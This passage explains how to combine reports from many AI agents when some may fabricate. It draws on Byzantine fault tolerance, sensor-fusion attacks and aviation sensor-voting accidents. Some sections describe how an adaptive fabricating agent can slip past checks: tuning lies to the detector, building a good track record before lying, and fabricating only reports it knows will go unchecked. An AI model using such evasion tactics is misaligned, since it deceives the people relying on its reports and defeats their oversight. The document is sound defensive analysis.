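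As the number of copies grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question, whether that is right or wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič also show that, for questions with two possible answers, a vote among any large number of copies differs in accuracy from a single copy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − r), where p is the model's average accuracy. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the limit is 3.2 percentage points.

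Averaging numbers has a similar limit. If a model tends to underestimate a company's revenue by $2 million, perhaps because it leaves out a subsidiary, averaging the answers of many copies removes the random variation but leaves the $2 million error.

### Why the average doesn't settle safety

The effective number of votes depends only on how pairs of agents behave. A consumer who wants to avoid acting on a false report needs to know how often a majority will be wrong together, and pairs don't determine that. Here are two groups of seven agents, each answering 100 yes/no questions:

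| Agents who are wrong | Questions in group A | Questions in group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 72 |
| One | 49 | 7 |
| Three | 0 | 21 |
| All seven | 3 | 0 |

If the errors fall evenly on all the agents, every agent in both groups is wrong on ten questions, and any two agents in the same group are both wrong on three. The correlation is then 0.22 in both groups, and the effective number of votes is exactly 3. But the majority in group B is never wrong, while the majority in group A is wrong on three questions. Requiring more votes wouldn't help group A, because all seven agents give the same wrong answer on those questions. He and Yu make the general point that two groups can have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations, yet differ greatly in how often many members endorse the same false claim.

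When a question has more than two possible answers, the consumer also has to consider whether the mistaken agents agree with each other. A wrong answer is more likely to win the vote if they all choose it than if they split their votes among several wrong answers.

### Seven revenue reports with fallible honest agents

In the example of the seven revenue reports, suppose the five honest agents are now each right only 80% of the time, and the two fabricators have settled on the same false figure, $53.0 million. The consumer accepts whichever figure gets the most votes.

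| How the five honest agents err | Chance that the right figure wins |
|---|---|
| Independently, each with a different wrong figure | 94% |
| Independently, but always with the fabricated figure | 74% |
| All together, as copies of one model | 80% |

In the first row, the fabricated figure never gets more than two votes, so three correct agents are enough to outvote it. In the second, every honest mistake adds a vote for the fabricated figure, $53.0 million. Three correct agents would lose by three votes to four, so at least four of the five have to be right. In the third, the five copies are either all right and win by five votes to two, or all wrong.

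So correlated agents aren't always the worst case, because the copies do better than independent agents that each tend to report the fabricated figure. Independent agents could easily have that tendency on a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer. They could also have it if the fabricated figure is a natural mistake, such as the previous year's revenue. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for agents that share biases and converge on the same incorrect reasoning.

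The copies are also worse because their failures look convincing. When the false figure wins among the independent agents in the second row, the vote is usually four to three, and a cautious consumer might look more closely at such a narrow result. If the consumer requires five votes out of seven, it accepts the false figure from these agents only 6% of the time, down from 26%. However, it accepts the right figure only 33% of the time and reaches no decision in the remaining 61%. The same requirement does not help with copies. The consumer still accepts a wrong figure 20% of the time, with five votes behind it, or all seven if the model's own mistake happens to be $53.0 million.

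### When agreement is too good to be true

If agents were independent, unanimity would be very strong evidence. Suppose seven agents, each right 80% of the time, are asked whether revenue rose, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If all seven answer "yes", each answer multiplies the odds in favor of "yes" by four, so the final odds are 16,384 to 1.

But seven independent agents of that accuracy would agree unanimously only about 21% of the time. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers are on each side in 61% of cases. A group that nearly always agrees on hard questions is therefore probably not independent. Agreement alone doesn't establish this, because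 easy questions and differences in ability can also produce it. On any one question, unanimous agreement also looks the same whether the panel is right or wrong.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how a small chance of a hidden fault affecting every source at once changes the odds. In one example, a witness at a police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But if the police have run the line-up badly, for instance by choosing fillers who look nothing like the culprit, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, a 1% chance of a bad line-up means that no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence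 than three.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose again that each is right 80% of the time, but that there is a 1% chance of a common fault, such as a corrupted file, that makes all of them answer "yes" regardless of the truth. If k agents all answer "yes", the odds that "yes" is correct are

(0.99 × 0.8ᵏ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.2ᵏ + 0.01)

| Agents, all answering "yes" | Odds with no common fault | Odds with a 1% common fault |
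|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 7 | 16,384 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 9 | 262,144 to 1 | 14 to 1 |

The odds that the answer is "yes" peak when four agents agree and then fall. When the answer is "yes", nine working agents would all say so only 13% of the time, whereas the fault produces nine "yes" answers every time. As more agents agree, the fault becomes a more likely explanation, and the odds eventually return to even.

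More accurate agents don't raise the limit by much. With a 1% common fault, the numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below 0.01, so the odds stay below 100 to 1 however accurate or numerous the agents are. If each agent is right 99% of the time, the odds peak at about 97 to 1 after two votes. A consumer who needs odds of 1,000 to 1 from unanimous agents has to know that the common fault occurs less than 0.1% of the time.

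A dissenting vote can make the majority more believable. If six agents answer "yes" and one answers "no", the common fault can't be present, because it would have produced seven "yes" answers. The odds that "yes" is correct are then 1,024 to 1, compared with 22 to 1 when all seven agree. This effect depends heavily on the fault always producing "yes". If the fault made each agent answer "yes" only 90% of the time, the odds would be about 90 to 1 with one dissenter and 44 to 1 with none. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule, under which a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin unanimously found him guilty of a capital crime.

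Extra votes can't hurt on average if the consumer knows about the possible fault, because the consumer can always discount them. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a consumer should ask fewer agents, only that it shouldn't count their reports as if they were independent. Gunn and colleagues also show that if the sources keep a little accuracy even under the fault, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again, because enough poor reports still add up to good evidence.

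### Separate budgets for honest mistakes

He and Yu use f only for agents that may do anything, and add two further limits for agents that follow the rules but judge badly. In their setting, AI validators vote on proposed changes to a computer system, such as giving an account write access to a production system it could previously only read. A change goes ahead if at least q of the N validators endorse it. A validator may check the evidence it received, vote once, sign its vote and still endorse a change that breaks a security rule. He and Yu call this an epistemic fault, and call such validators "honest" only in the sense that they follow the voting procedure.

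Their first new limit, e, is the largest number of honest validators that will endorse the same invalid proposal. The second, u, is the largest number of honest validators that will fail to support a valid proposal because they reject it, abstain, run out of time or return something unreadable. Three conditions on q follow.

An invalid proposal can collect at most f votes from Byzantine validators and e from honest ones, so the threshold q must be greater than f + e to stop it.

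Two conflicting proposals must not both pass. Any two groups of q validators out of N have at least 2q − N members in common. If this overlap is larger than f, it includes an honest validator, who would have had to vote for both proposals, and honest validators vote only once. So the second condition is 2q − N > f. It doesn't involve e, because an honest validator who is mistaken still votes only once.

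A valid proposal must be able to pass even if all f Byzantine validators withhold their votes. Up to u of the N − f honest validators can't be relied on to vote for it either, so the number of votes required, q, must satisfy q ≤ N − f − u.

With N = 10, f = 1, e = 3 and u = 1, the first condition requires a threshold of at least 5, the second at least 6, and the third at most 8, so thresholds of 6, 7 and 8 all work. If e rises to 7, the first condition requires at least 9 while the third still allows at most 8, so no threshold works. This group can withstand an e of at most 6, and at that level only a threshold of 8 works. When e and u are both zero and N = 3f + 1, the only threshold that meets all three conditions is q = 2f + 1, the standard threshold in Byzantine protocols.

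Keeping the budgets separate takes far fewer validators than treating the mistaken validators as Byzantine. For f = 1 and e = 3, the old rule with f + e in place of f needs 13 validators. With separate budgets and u = 1, seven are enough, with a threshold of 5. The old rule needs more because it guards against equivocation, which honestly mistaken validators don't commit.

A single consumer can drop the condition about conflicting proposals because it sees every vote. Suppose the seven agents in the running example vote on whether a proposed revenue figure is correct, and two of them are fabricators. The threshold q must then satisfy q > 2 + e and q ≤ 5 − u, which is possible only if e + u is at most 2. If one honest agent might endorse a false figure or fail to endorse a true one (e = 1 and u = 1), the consumer has to require exactly four votes. This agrees with the honest-majority rule,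 under which seven agents can withstand three faulty ones. But if the five honest agents are copies that can all endorse a false figure at once, then e = 5 and no threshold works.

He and Yu also prove that some assumption like e is unavoidable. If nothing limits how the validators err, they could give an invalid proposal any set of votes that a counting rule would accept. A guarantee of correctness therefore needs something besides the votes: a mechanical test of validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest validators go wrong together. Their guarantee relies on the last of these, so it is only as good as the estimate of e.

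Nobody has yet supplied that estimate. In an example from He and Yu, seven clones of one model are compared with a mixed group of seven drawn from three model families, with f = 1 in both. The clones have e = 5 and u = 2, so they would need a threshold of 7 but can't support one above 4. The mixed group has e = 2 and u = 1, and works with a threshold of 5. These budgets are invented for illustration. He and Yu describe how to measure real ones, using tasks with known answers, but report no measurements. They treat variety in models, prompts and providers as only a promising way to lower e, partly because separately written versions of conventional programs have failed together.

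Measuring e would be difficult because the failures that matter most are rare. He and Yu define e for a chosen risk δ, the accepted probability that the number of false endorsements will exceed e. Suppose the errors of groups A and B in the earlier table were all false endorsements. At δ = 5%, group A has e = 1 and group B has e = 3, so group A looks safer. At δ = 1%, group B still has e = 3, but group A has e = 7, because its unanimous failures on 3% of questions now count. A tester also needs many questions to justify a small δ. If 500 test questions produce no joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). By the reasoning of Gunn and colleagues, a rate that high would limit the odds from unanimous agents to less than 170 to 1.

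The estimate would also go out of date, because it applies only to particular models, prompts, tools and kinds of question. He and Yu recommend repeating the tests about every 30 days, and immediately after any change of model version. Even a fresh estimate describes only the questions in the test set, so an adversary who can choose the agents' questions can pick the rare ones on which they all fail.

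## What the theory says when a fabricator knows the detector

An adaptive fabricator knows or learns how the consumer checks reports and chooses fabrications that will pass. The guarantees about masking already cover this case. For example, the median of seven reports stays within the honest range whatever three faulty agents send, even if they know that the consumer takes a median. Detection has no such guarantee, because a fabricator who knows what an outlier detector counts as an outlier can avoid sending one.

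### A fabrication that overlaps the honest reports

In the earlier example with five ranges, Marzullo's method exposed source E, which had fabricated a range of 14 to 16. The four honest ranges were 8 to 12, 9 to 11, 9.5 to 12.5 and 7 to 10.5. Suppose E reports 10.4 to 13 instead.

| | E reports 14 to 16 | E reports 10.4 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Fused range | 9.5 to 10.5 | 9.5 to 11 |
| Brooks-Iyengar estimate | 10.0 | 10.4 |
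| Reports exposed | E | None |

Four ranges now overlap from 9.5 to 10.4, all five from 10.4 to 10.5, and four again from 10.5 to 11. Weighting the midpoints (9.95, 10.45 and 10.75) by 4, 5 and 4 gives a Brooks-Iyengar estimate of 10.39. Every report overlaps the fused range, so the consumer has no reason to suspect E.

E's fabrication goes unnoticed, but the spread of the honest reports limits its effect. Any point in the fused range lies in at least four of the five reports, and so in at least three of the four honest ones. Only points from 9 to 11 lie in that many honest reports, so the fused range can't extend beyond them, whatever E reports. The Brooks-Iyengar estimate stays between 9.5 and 10.5, where all four honest ranges overlap.

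*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang and Lv, 2021) separates masking from detection in a similar way. A car in a convoy has several sensors that measure the distance to the car ahead, and an attacker can corrupt fewer than half of them at any moment. With N sensors, of which at most q are corrupt, the method averages the readings in every group of N − q sensors. It picks the group whose readings are all closest to their average, and uses that average as the distance. Yang and Lv prove that the error is never more than three times the largest possible noise in a sensor, whatever the attacker does.

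For example, suppose the true distance is 5.1 meters, two honest sensors read 5.0 and 5.2, and the attacker controls a third. If the third sensor reads 9.0, the method averages the honest pair and gets 5.1. If it reads 5.3, the closest pair is 5.2 and 5.3, and the method gets 5.25. This result uses the corrupt reading in place of an honest one, but the error is only 0.15 meters, within the proven limit of 0.3.

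This method works even if nobody knows how noisy the sensors are. Detection does require that knowledge, because the detector has to decide which differences noise could explain. Yang and Lv acknowledge that an attack can stay within that range. In one simulation, where the noise was at most 0.5, they gave one of three sensors random errors with a standard deviation of 10. Their alarm, which checked windows of time, caught every attack. But the step that identifies the corrupt sensor succeeded in only 13 of 20 tests, even though the errors were not chosen to evade it.

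### False data that fits the equations

Some detectors check whether readings of different quantities are consistent. Suppose meters on an electricity grid show 10 units of power flowing into a junction on one line, and 6 and 4 units flowing out on two others. If an attacker changes the 10 to 12, the readings no longer balance. If the attacker also changes the 6 to 8, they balance again.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general version of this for a standard linear model of a grid. Let z be the list of meter readings and x the unknown state of the grid. A matrix H, which depends on the layout of the grid, gives the readings that each state would produce. The control center finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large. An attacker who wants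 to shift the estimate by c adds Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before, so if the original readings pass the test, the false ones do too. The shift c can be as large as the attacker likes. More elaborate methods for finding groups of related bad readings don't help, because they rely on the same residual to detect errors.

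This is consistent with the limits on harm in the previous examples, which depended on a majority of honest sources for the quantity in question. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to corrupt only 10 to set one chosen variable to a false value. More than 99% of the meters were uncorrupted, but too few of them were relevant to that variable. The fault bound therefore has to hold for each quantity separately. An agent that alone supplies a company's revenue, costs and profit can likewise invent three consistent figures, and six honest agents working on other questions won't expose it.

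The attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is generally hard to obtain, and must control the right meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) discuss these obstacles in the journal version of *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*. They also extend the attack to exploit the measurement error that the control center normally tolerates, which increases the attack's impact.

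### How much a detector tolerates

*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, 2016) calculates how large an undetected lie can be when cars report their positions to an automatic controller. The detector uses a car's last reported position and its speed to work out where the car could be now. If the new report is outside that range, the detector subtracts a small allowance from the excess and adds the rest to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

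Suppose a car could be anywhere from 100 to 102 meters along the road, the allowance is 0.5 meters and the threshold is 2 meters. If the running total is zero, a false report of up to 104.5 meters raises no alarm. A report of 104 meters adds 1.5 meters to the running total, so the next report can be at most 1 meter outside the possible range without raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches smaller lies, but ordinary noise then sets off more false alarms.

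Small lies can also add up, because the detector starts each prediction from the last reported position, which may already be false. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos deal with this by assuming that an attack lasts no longer than a car takes to cross the intersection, so at least one of any two reports separated by that much time is genuine. Their controller then masks the lies the detector misses by choosing speeds that are safe for every position the car could be in.

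Khazraei and Pajic describe some control systems as "perfectly attackable", meaning that an attacker who falsifies sensor readings can make the estimation error grow without limit and never trigger the alarm. For the standard linear model, this is possible only if the system is unstable, so small deviations grow unless the controller corrects them, and the attacker controls the right sensors.

The damage also depends on what the attacker sees before sending a report. Source E needed to know roughly where the other ranges would overlap before it could choose 10.4 to 13. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, 2016) considers vehicle sensors that share a communication line, so a sensor that transmits late can read the others' ranges first. The attacker wants to widen the fused range without being caught, because the system raises a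 safety alert if any part of the range is unsafe. The paper recommends that the most precise sensors transmit first. In the worst case, an attacker can do the most damage by controlling the most precise sensors and gains nothing by controlling the least precise.

With AI agents, the consumer can also hide every report until all the agents have answered. This won't stop a fabricator who can guess what honest agents will report. For example, a company's revenue last year is often a good guide to its revenue this year.

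### When the reports contain no information

No method of combining reports can recover the truth once half of the sensors are corrupt, as Kosut and Tong (2006) show in *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*. The attacker makes the corrupt half behave exactly as honest sensors would if a different message were true. The fusion center then receives reports from two equally large groups, each consistent, and can only guess which is honest. If fewer than half are corrupt, Kosut and Tong prove that the fusion center can receive information as fast as if all the sensors were honest. They assume that every honest sensor knows the right message exactly and that the fusion center can reliably query individual sensors.

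Honest agents that make mistakes lower this critical fraction. Suppose honest agents answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and the fabricators know the right answer and always give the wrong one. If 37.5% of the agents are fabricators, 80% of the other 62.5% give the right answer, which is half of all agents. Any given agent is then equally likely to say "yes" whether the truth is "yes" or "no", so the votes contain no information. Fabricators who don't know the right answer can only reverse their own findings, which are sometimes wrong, so half of the agents must be fabricators to have the same effect.

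| Accuracy of honest agents | Critical fraction if fabricators know the answer | Critical fraction if they reverse their own findings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that agents err independently and that the consumer has no track record to tell them apart. In an influential analysis, Marano, Matta and Tong assumed that the attackers know the truth. Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013), in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, call this the extreme case and study attackers who don't know the truth.

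In their model, each sensor reports one of M symbols, and a corrupt sensor replaces its own finding with one of the other symbols at random. The critical fraction is (M − 1)/M. With four symbols, it is 75%, and a finding of "A" is then equally likely to reach the fusion center as any of the four symbols. With 256 symbols, the attacker must corrupt 99.6% of the sensors.

This suggests asking agents for a precise figure instead of a yes or no, because fabricators who guess at random will rarely give the same wrong answer. But if the fabricators can agree on one false figure, Kosut and Tong's argument applies, and half of the agents are enough to defeat the check, however many possible answers there are.

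### Why agents are harder to check than sensors

A numerical lie has to be small to escape an outlier test, so it usually does little harm. Categorical answers lack this protection because they can't be slightly wrong. If honest agents disagree about whether a contract allows early termination, a few fabricated votes can change the result from the right answer to the opposite one, and those votes don't look unusual because some honest agents gave the same answer.

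The same problem arises when the consumer turns a number into a decision. In an earlier example, two fabricated reports of 500 raised the median only from 100 to 101, and two reports of 102 would have done the same without standing out. If the consumer approves a loan whenever the figure is above 100.5, that small increase turns a rejection into an approval.

A consumer can get some protection by accepting the leading answer only when it is more than f votes ahead. Even if all f fabricators voted for it, it would still be the most common answer among the honest agents. With f = 2, the consumer can safely accept a vote of five to two but not four to three. However, fabricators can often prevent a decision under this rule, much as the attacker in the study by Ivanov and colleagues tries to set off needless safety alerts.

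Another common defense is to trust agents according to their track records, but an adaptive fabricator can build up a good record and then exploit it. Suppose one agent has answered 99 of 100 test questions correctly, and three others have each been right 80% of the time. If the consumer takes those records at face value, the first agent's answer to a yes/no question multiplies the odds by 99, while the other three together multiply them by only 64 (4 × 4 × 4) in the other direction. The first agent can answer a hundred questions honestly, then fabricate the answer to an important one and overrule the other three. Kosut and Tong rejected the strategy of first identifying an honest sensor and then trusting it because a corrupt sensor can behave honestly for any length of time.

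Some systems update reputations without any outside evidence. In a scheme that Nadendla and colleagues extend, the fusion center counts how often each sensor disagrees with the fused decision over a period, and drops those that disagree too often. This works as long as the fused decision is usually right. If fabricators start winning votes, honest sources will disagree with the fused decision and lose their reputations. An agent's confidence score for itself is even weaker evidence.

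Finally, physics constrains sensor readings much more than anything constrains text. A car can't jump 50 meters between two readings, so a detector can reject a report that it did. Ivanov and colleagues use this kind of knowledge to carry past readings forward and combine them with current ones, and prove that the fused range is never wider as a result. Text reports are harder to reject this way, because revenue can double in a year and a contract can contain almost any clause. Accounts do have to add up, but a fabricator can pass that check with a consistent set of false figures.

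Agent reports have one advantage over sensor readings: the consumer can usually check them against the source afterward. A sensor often measures something that is gone a moment later, but the accounts an agent was supposed to read are usually still there.

### Secured sources and active tests

One defense is to secure a few sources so that the attacker can't corrupt them. Even one secured source would break the tie in Kosut and Tong's argument, because the fusion center could check which half of the sources matches it. For agents, a secured source might be a direct database query or a person who opens the accounts.

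A secured source also has to be precise. In the five-range example, securing the source that reports 9 to 11 wouldn't expose E's range of 10.4 to 13, since the two overlap, but a secured source that reports 9.8 to 10.2 would. This fits Ivanov and colleagues' advice to protect the most precise sensors first.

*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) adds an active test. The attacker knows how a drone moves, how its controller works and what the detector tolerates, so it can feed the drone false satellite-navigation and laser readings that look normal. The defender makes small changes to the drone's controls. A genuine sensor registers the resulting movement, while the false readings follow the path the drone would have taken without the changes.

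The defender uses the secured sensors to work out which states the drone could be in, and therefore which readings each suspect sensor could produce if it were not compromised. A reading outside that set indicates that the sensor is compromised. Tian and colleagues choose the changes to separate the genuine readings from the attacker's likely readings, and prove that an attack is detectable once the two sets no longer overlap. They tested the method in simulation. It relies on the attacker not knowing about the changes, which must be large enough to show up in the readings but small enough not to disrupt the flight.

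The equivalent for an agent would be a question that it can answer only by doing the work, such as what the first footnote on page 37 of the accounts refers to. A correct answer would be good evidence that the agent had opened the file, but it wouldn't prove that the revenue figure came from there.

### Random checks

Kosut and Tong's own method checks each piece of a message after a sensor sends it. The fusion center randomly assigns every possible piece to a bin, sends these assignments to a random selection of sensors, and requests the bin that contains the true piece. It accepts the piece it received if more than half of the replies match that piece's bin. With 100 bins, a false piece has a 1% chance of being in the same bin as the true one. The replies are much shorter than the piece, so for long messages the checking adds almost nothing to the total amount of data the sensors send.

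The fusion center has to draw new bins for every check. If the bins stayed the same, a corrupt sensor could look for a false piece in the same bin as the true one, and the check would be useless.

Checking an agent's report against the accounts may take nearly as much work as writing it, so a consumer may be able to check only a sample. Suppose the consumer checks each report with probability 5%, independently of the others, and a check always reveals a fabrication. A source that fabricates k reports then escapes with probability 0.95ᵏ, which is about 8% for 50 fabrications. The table also shows what happens if a check reveals a fabrication only half the time.

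| Fabricated reports | Caught if every check is conclusive | Caught if half are conclusive | Caught if the source can predict the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 0% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 0% |

Random checks usually catch habitual fabricators, but a single decisive lie has a 95% chance of getting through. It therefore makes sense to check all of the most consequential reports and sample the rest. Checks might also deter fabrication. If a source gains G from each lie that gets through and loses L when caught, lying leaves it worse off on average once L is more than 19 times G. But this only deters a source that responds to incentives, and an agent that fills a gap with its own prediction may not be weighing gains against losses.

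The last column of the table assumes that the source knows in advance which reports the consumer will check and fabricates only the others. This could happen if, for example, the consumer always checks the first 50 of 1,000 reports, or draws a random sample but reveals it too early. The consumer should therefore draw the sample at random after the reports have arrived. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, treats the fusion center and the corrupt sensors as opponents in a game and finds a related need for unpredictability. In some of the games, including one with 8 corrupt sensors out of 20, no pair of fixed strategies is stable, so the equilibrium requires random choices.

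Predictable checks also mislead the consumer about how much fabrication there is. If 50 of 1,000 reports are fabricated, a random sample of 50 will contain 2.5 of them on average, which lets the consumer estimate the rate and choose a suitable fault bound. If the source knows which 50 reports the consumer will check, it will keep its fabrications out of that sample, and the consumer may decide to trust the source more and check it less.

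## The record of deployed systems: aircraft instruments, replicated software and agent pipelines

Airbus A320-family airliners carry three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the flight-control computers use the readings to stop the pilot from raising the nose that far. Voting among three sensors can withstand one fault of any kind, but accident investigators have documented a case in which two sensors failed together.

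### Two frozen sensors against a working one

On November 27, 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T took off from Perpignan, France, to check the systems of an A320 that the airline was about to return to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that water had entered sensors 1 and 2 and frozen during the cruise (findings reproduced in Albright, 2016). Sensor 3 kept working. The other two stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the BEA's *Information Sheet I* confirms that they stayed in those positions until the end of the flight, about 40 minutes later.

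Those angles were normal for level cruise, so the stuck readings were roughly right at first, and comparing the three sensors could not have revealed the problem. The readings became wrong only when the aircraft slowed and its real angle of attack rose. Suppose sensor 3 then read 15 degrees. The median of 3.8, 4.2 and 15 is 4.2, and a rule that rejects the outlier would reject the 15. The A320 used an outlier-rejection rule, so it discarded the only correct reading. A participant in *Airbus crash/training flight* (2010), an online discussion among pilots, quotes the BEA's report as saying that "this vote is not apparent for the pilots".

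The crew wanted to check that the computers would prevent a stall at low speed. Airbus specified an altitude of about 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000. They let the speed drop and waited for the protection to act, but it never did, because the computers were still using an angle of attack of about 4 degrees. At 99 knots the stall warning sounded and the captain applied full thrust. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer fully nose-up, and the crew lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning, and all seven people on board died. The BEA blamed the improvised demonstration as well as the blocked sensors, so the vote was only one of several causes.

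The stall warning came from sensor 3, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. That sensor had lost the vote in the flight-control computers but could still set off an alarm, because the warning didn't need a majority. A consumer of agent reports could likewise take the majority's answer for routine purposes but stop to investigate if even one agent reports a serious danger. That would help in deVadoss and Artzt's example of the car, where four modules report a plastic bag and one reports a person. But a single faulty agent can then cause any number of false alarms.

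Another clue came from the aircraft's weight, which two computers calculated in different ways. One estimated it from the angle of attack, and the other subtracted the fuel burned from the takeoff weight. The results diverged and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it. The second estimate was a form of outside check because it didn't depend on the angle-of-attack sensors, so the two frozen ones couldn't outvote it.

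The pilots in the online discussion disagreed about whether the aircraft should have warned the crew. One argued that even if a computer can't determine which sensor is right, it can at least indicate that the three disagree. Another replied that no general method handles common-cause failures, and that extra detection equipment may be less reliable than the simple system it is meant to protect. The first argument seems stronger for agents, because a consumer can pass on the dissenting answer along with the majority's with almost no extra work, and a person who reads both may know which to believe.

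### When the vote blames the wrong source

Six years later, two of the three sensors froze on an A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to an interim report by the German investigation bureau, BFU (2015), the computers rejected any sensor that differed from the average of all three by more than a threshold. Unless one of the first two had been rejected, the computers used only those two for later calculations and the third only for comparison.

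This rule always favors a pair that agrees. If two sensors read a and the third reads b, the average is (2a + b)/3. The third reading is then twice as far from the average as the other two, whether or not it is correct.

On the A321, the stuck readings caused the opposite error from the one on Flight 888T. The angle that triggers the stall protection falls as an aircraft flies faster, and it fell below the stuck readings of about 4.5 degrees. The computers therefore treated a normal climb as an approaching stall and pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain had to pull the sidestick all the way back to stop the descent. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that still worked.

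The crew then received a failure message for sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed its readings, if necessary, and the crew did so, but it had no effect. The technicians then looked at the readings themselves and realized that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, which disabled the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally again and landed safely. The computers' fault detection had flagged the working sensor, and the technicians found the real fault because the aircraft had sent them all three sensors' readings as well as the failure message.

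Under the emergency procedure that Airbus then issued, pilots in this situation switch off two of the three units to disable a protection that is relying on bad data.

Air France Flight 447 is a different kind of common-cause failure. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals obstructed the tubes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) explains that the computers normally used the median of three airspeeds, rejected one that strayed too far from the other two, and rejected the remaining two if those also disagreed. On Flight 447, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the computers rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections. The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, but the pilot flying responded to the sudden handover with a series of inappropriate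 control inputs, according to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*. All 228 people on board died.

The comparison worked better on Flight 447 than on Flight 888T because the iced tubes gave inconsistent speeds, which let the computers detect a problem. But when a system gives no answer, safety depends on what takes over. If a system that uses agent reports stops when the agents disagree and passes the question to a person, that person needs enough time and evidence to answer it.

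Comparison can also shut down working equipment. *A real-world Byzantine failure* (Daniels, 2021) describes an A330 whose three primary flight-control computers all shut down while it was landing at Taipei. Each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel that checked each other, but the channels weren't synchronized closely enough. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers didn't work, and the aircraft stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway. Two agents that look up a changing figure at slightly different moments could fail a strict comparison for the same reason.

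### Clocks that reject false time

The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which sets the clocks of computers across the internet, uses an adapted version of Marzullo's method. A computer asks several servers for the time and uses each reply to calculate a range for the error in its own clock. It first looks for a point that lies in every range. If there is none, it allows for one false server, then two, and so on, as long as they would be a minority. Servers whose ranges don't fit the result are called "falsetickers", and the computer ignores them.

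Suppose three servers indicate that a computer's clock is 3 to 7, 4 to 8 and 5 to 9 milliseconds slow, while two others indicate that it is 12 years fast. No value lies in more than three of the five ranges. Three ranges overlap from 5 to 7 milliseconds, so the computer accepts that correction and discards the two false servers.

On November 19, 2012, two widely used time servers at the US Naval Observatory began giving the year as 2000. Some routers, telephone systems and login servers adopted the wrong year and failed. Under the rule for choosing among time servers, a computer that consulted both faulty ones also needed at least three working servers to outvote them. With only two, there would have been no majority, and with none, all its servers would have agreed on the wrong year.

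NTP suits this method unusually well because there is one correct time, the replies are numbers, and a computer can calculate each reply's error margin from network delays and the server's own data. But NTP servers can still share a time source. In January 2016, faulty data from GPS satellites put many timing receivers off by about 13 microseconds. That error was too small to matter to most computers on the internet, but a larger one could have misled many servers at once, so consulting more of them might not have helped.

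### Programs written by different people

Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from one specification and the results are put to a vote. Supporters hoped that separate teams would make independent mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

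Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version first had to pass 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs.

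Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level but cautioned against generalizing from a single program.

The failures were still far from identical. The published counts imply that when one version failed, another version chosen at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% across all inputs. A designer who assumed that the versions failed independently would have badly underestimated the risk of a joint failure, even though any two versions rarely failed together.

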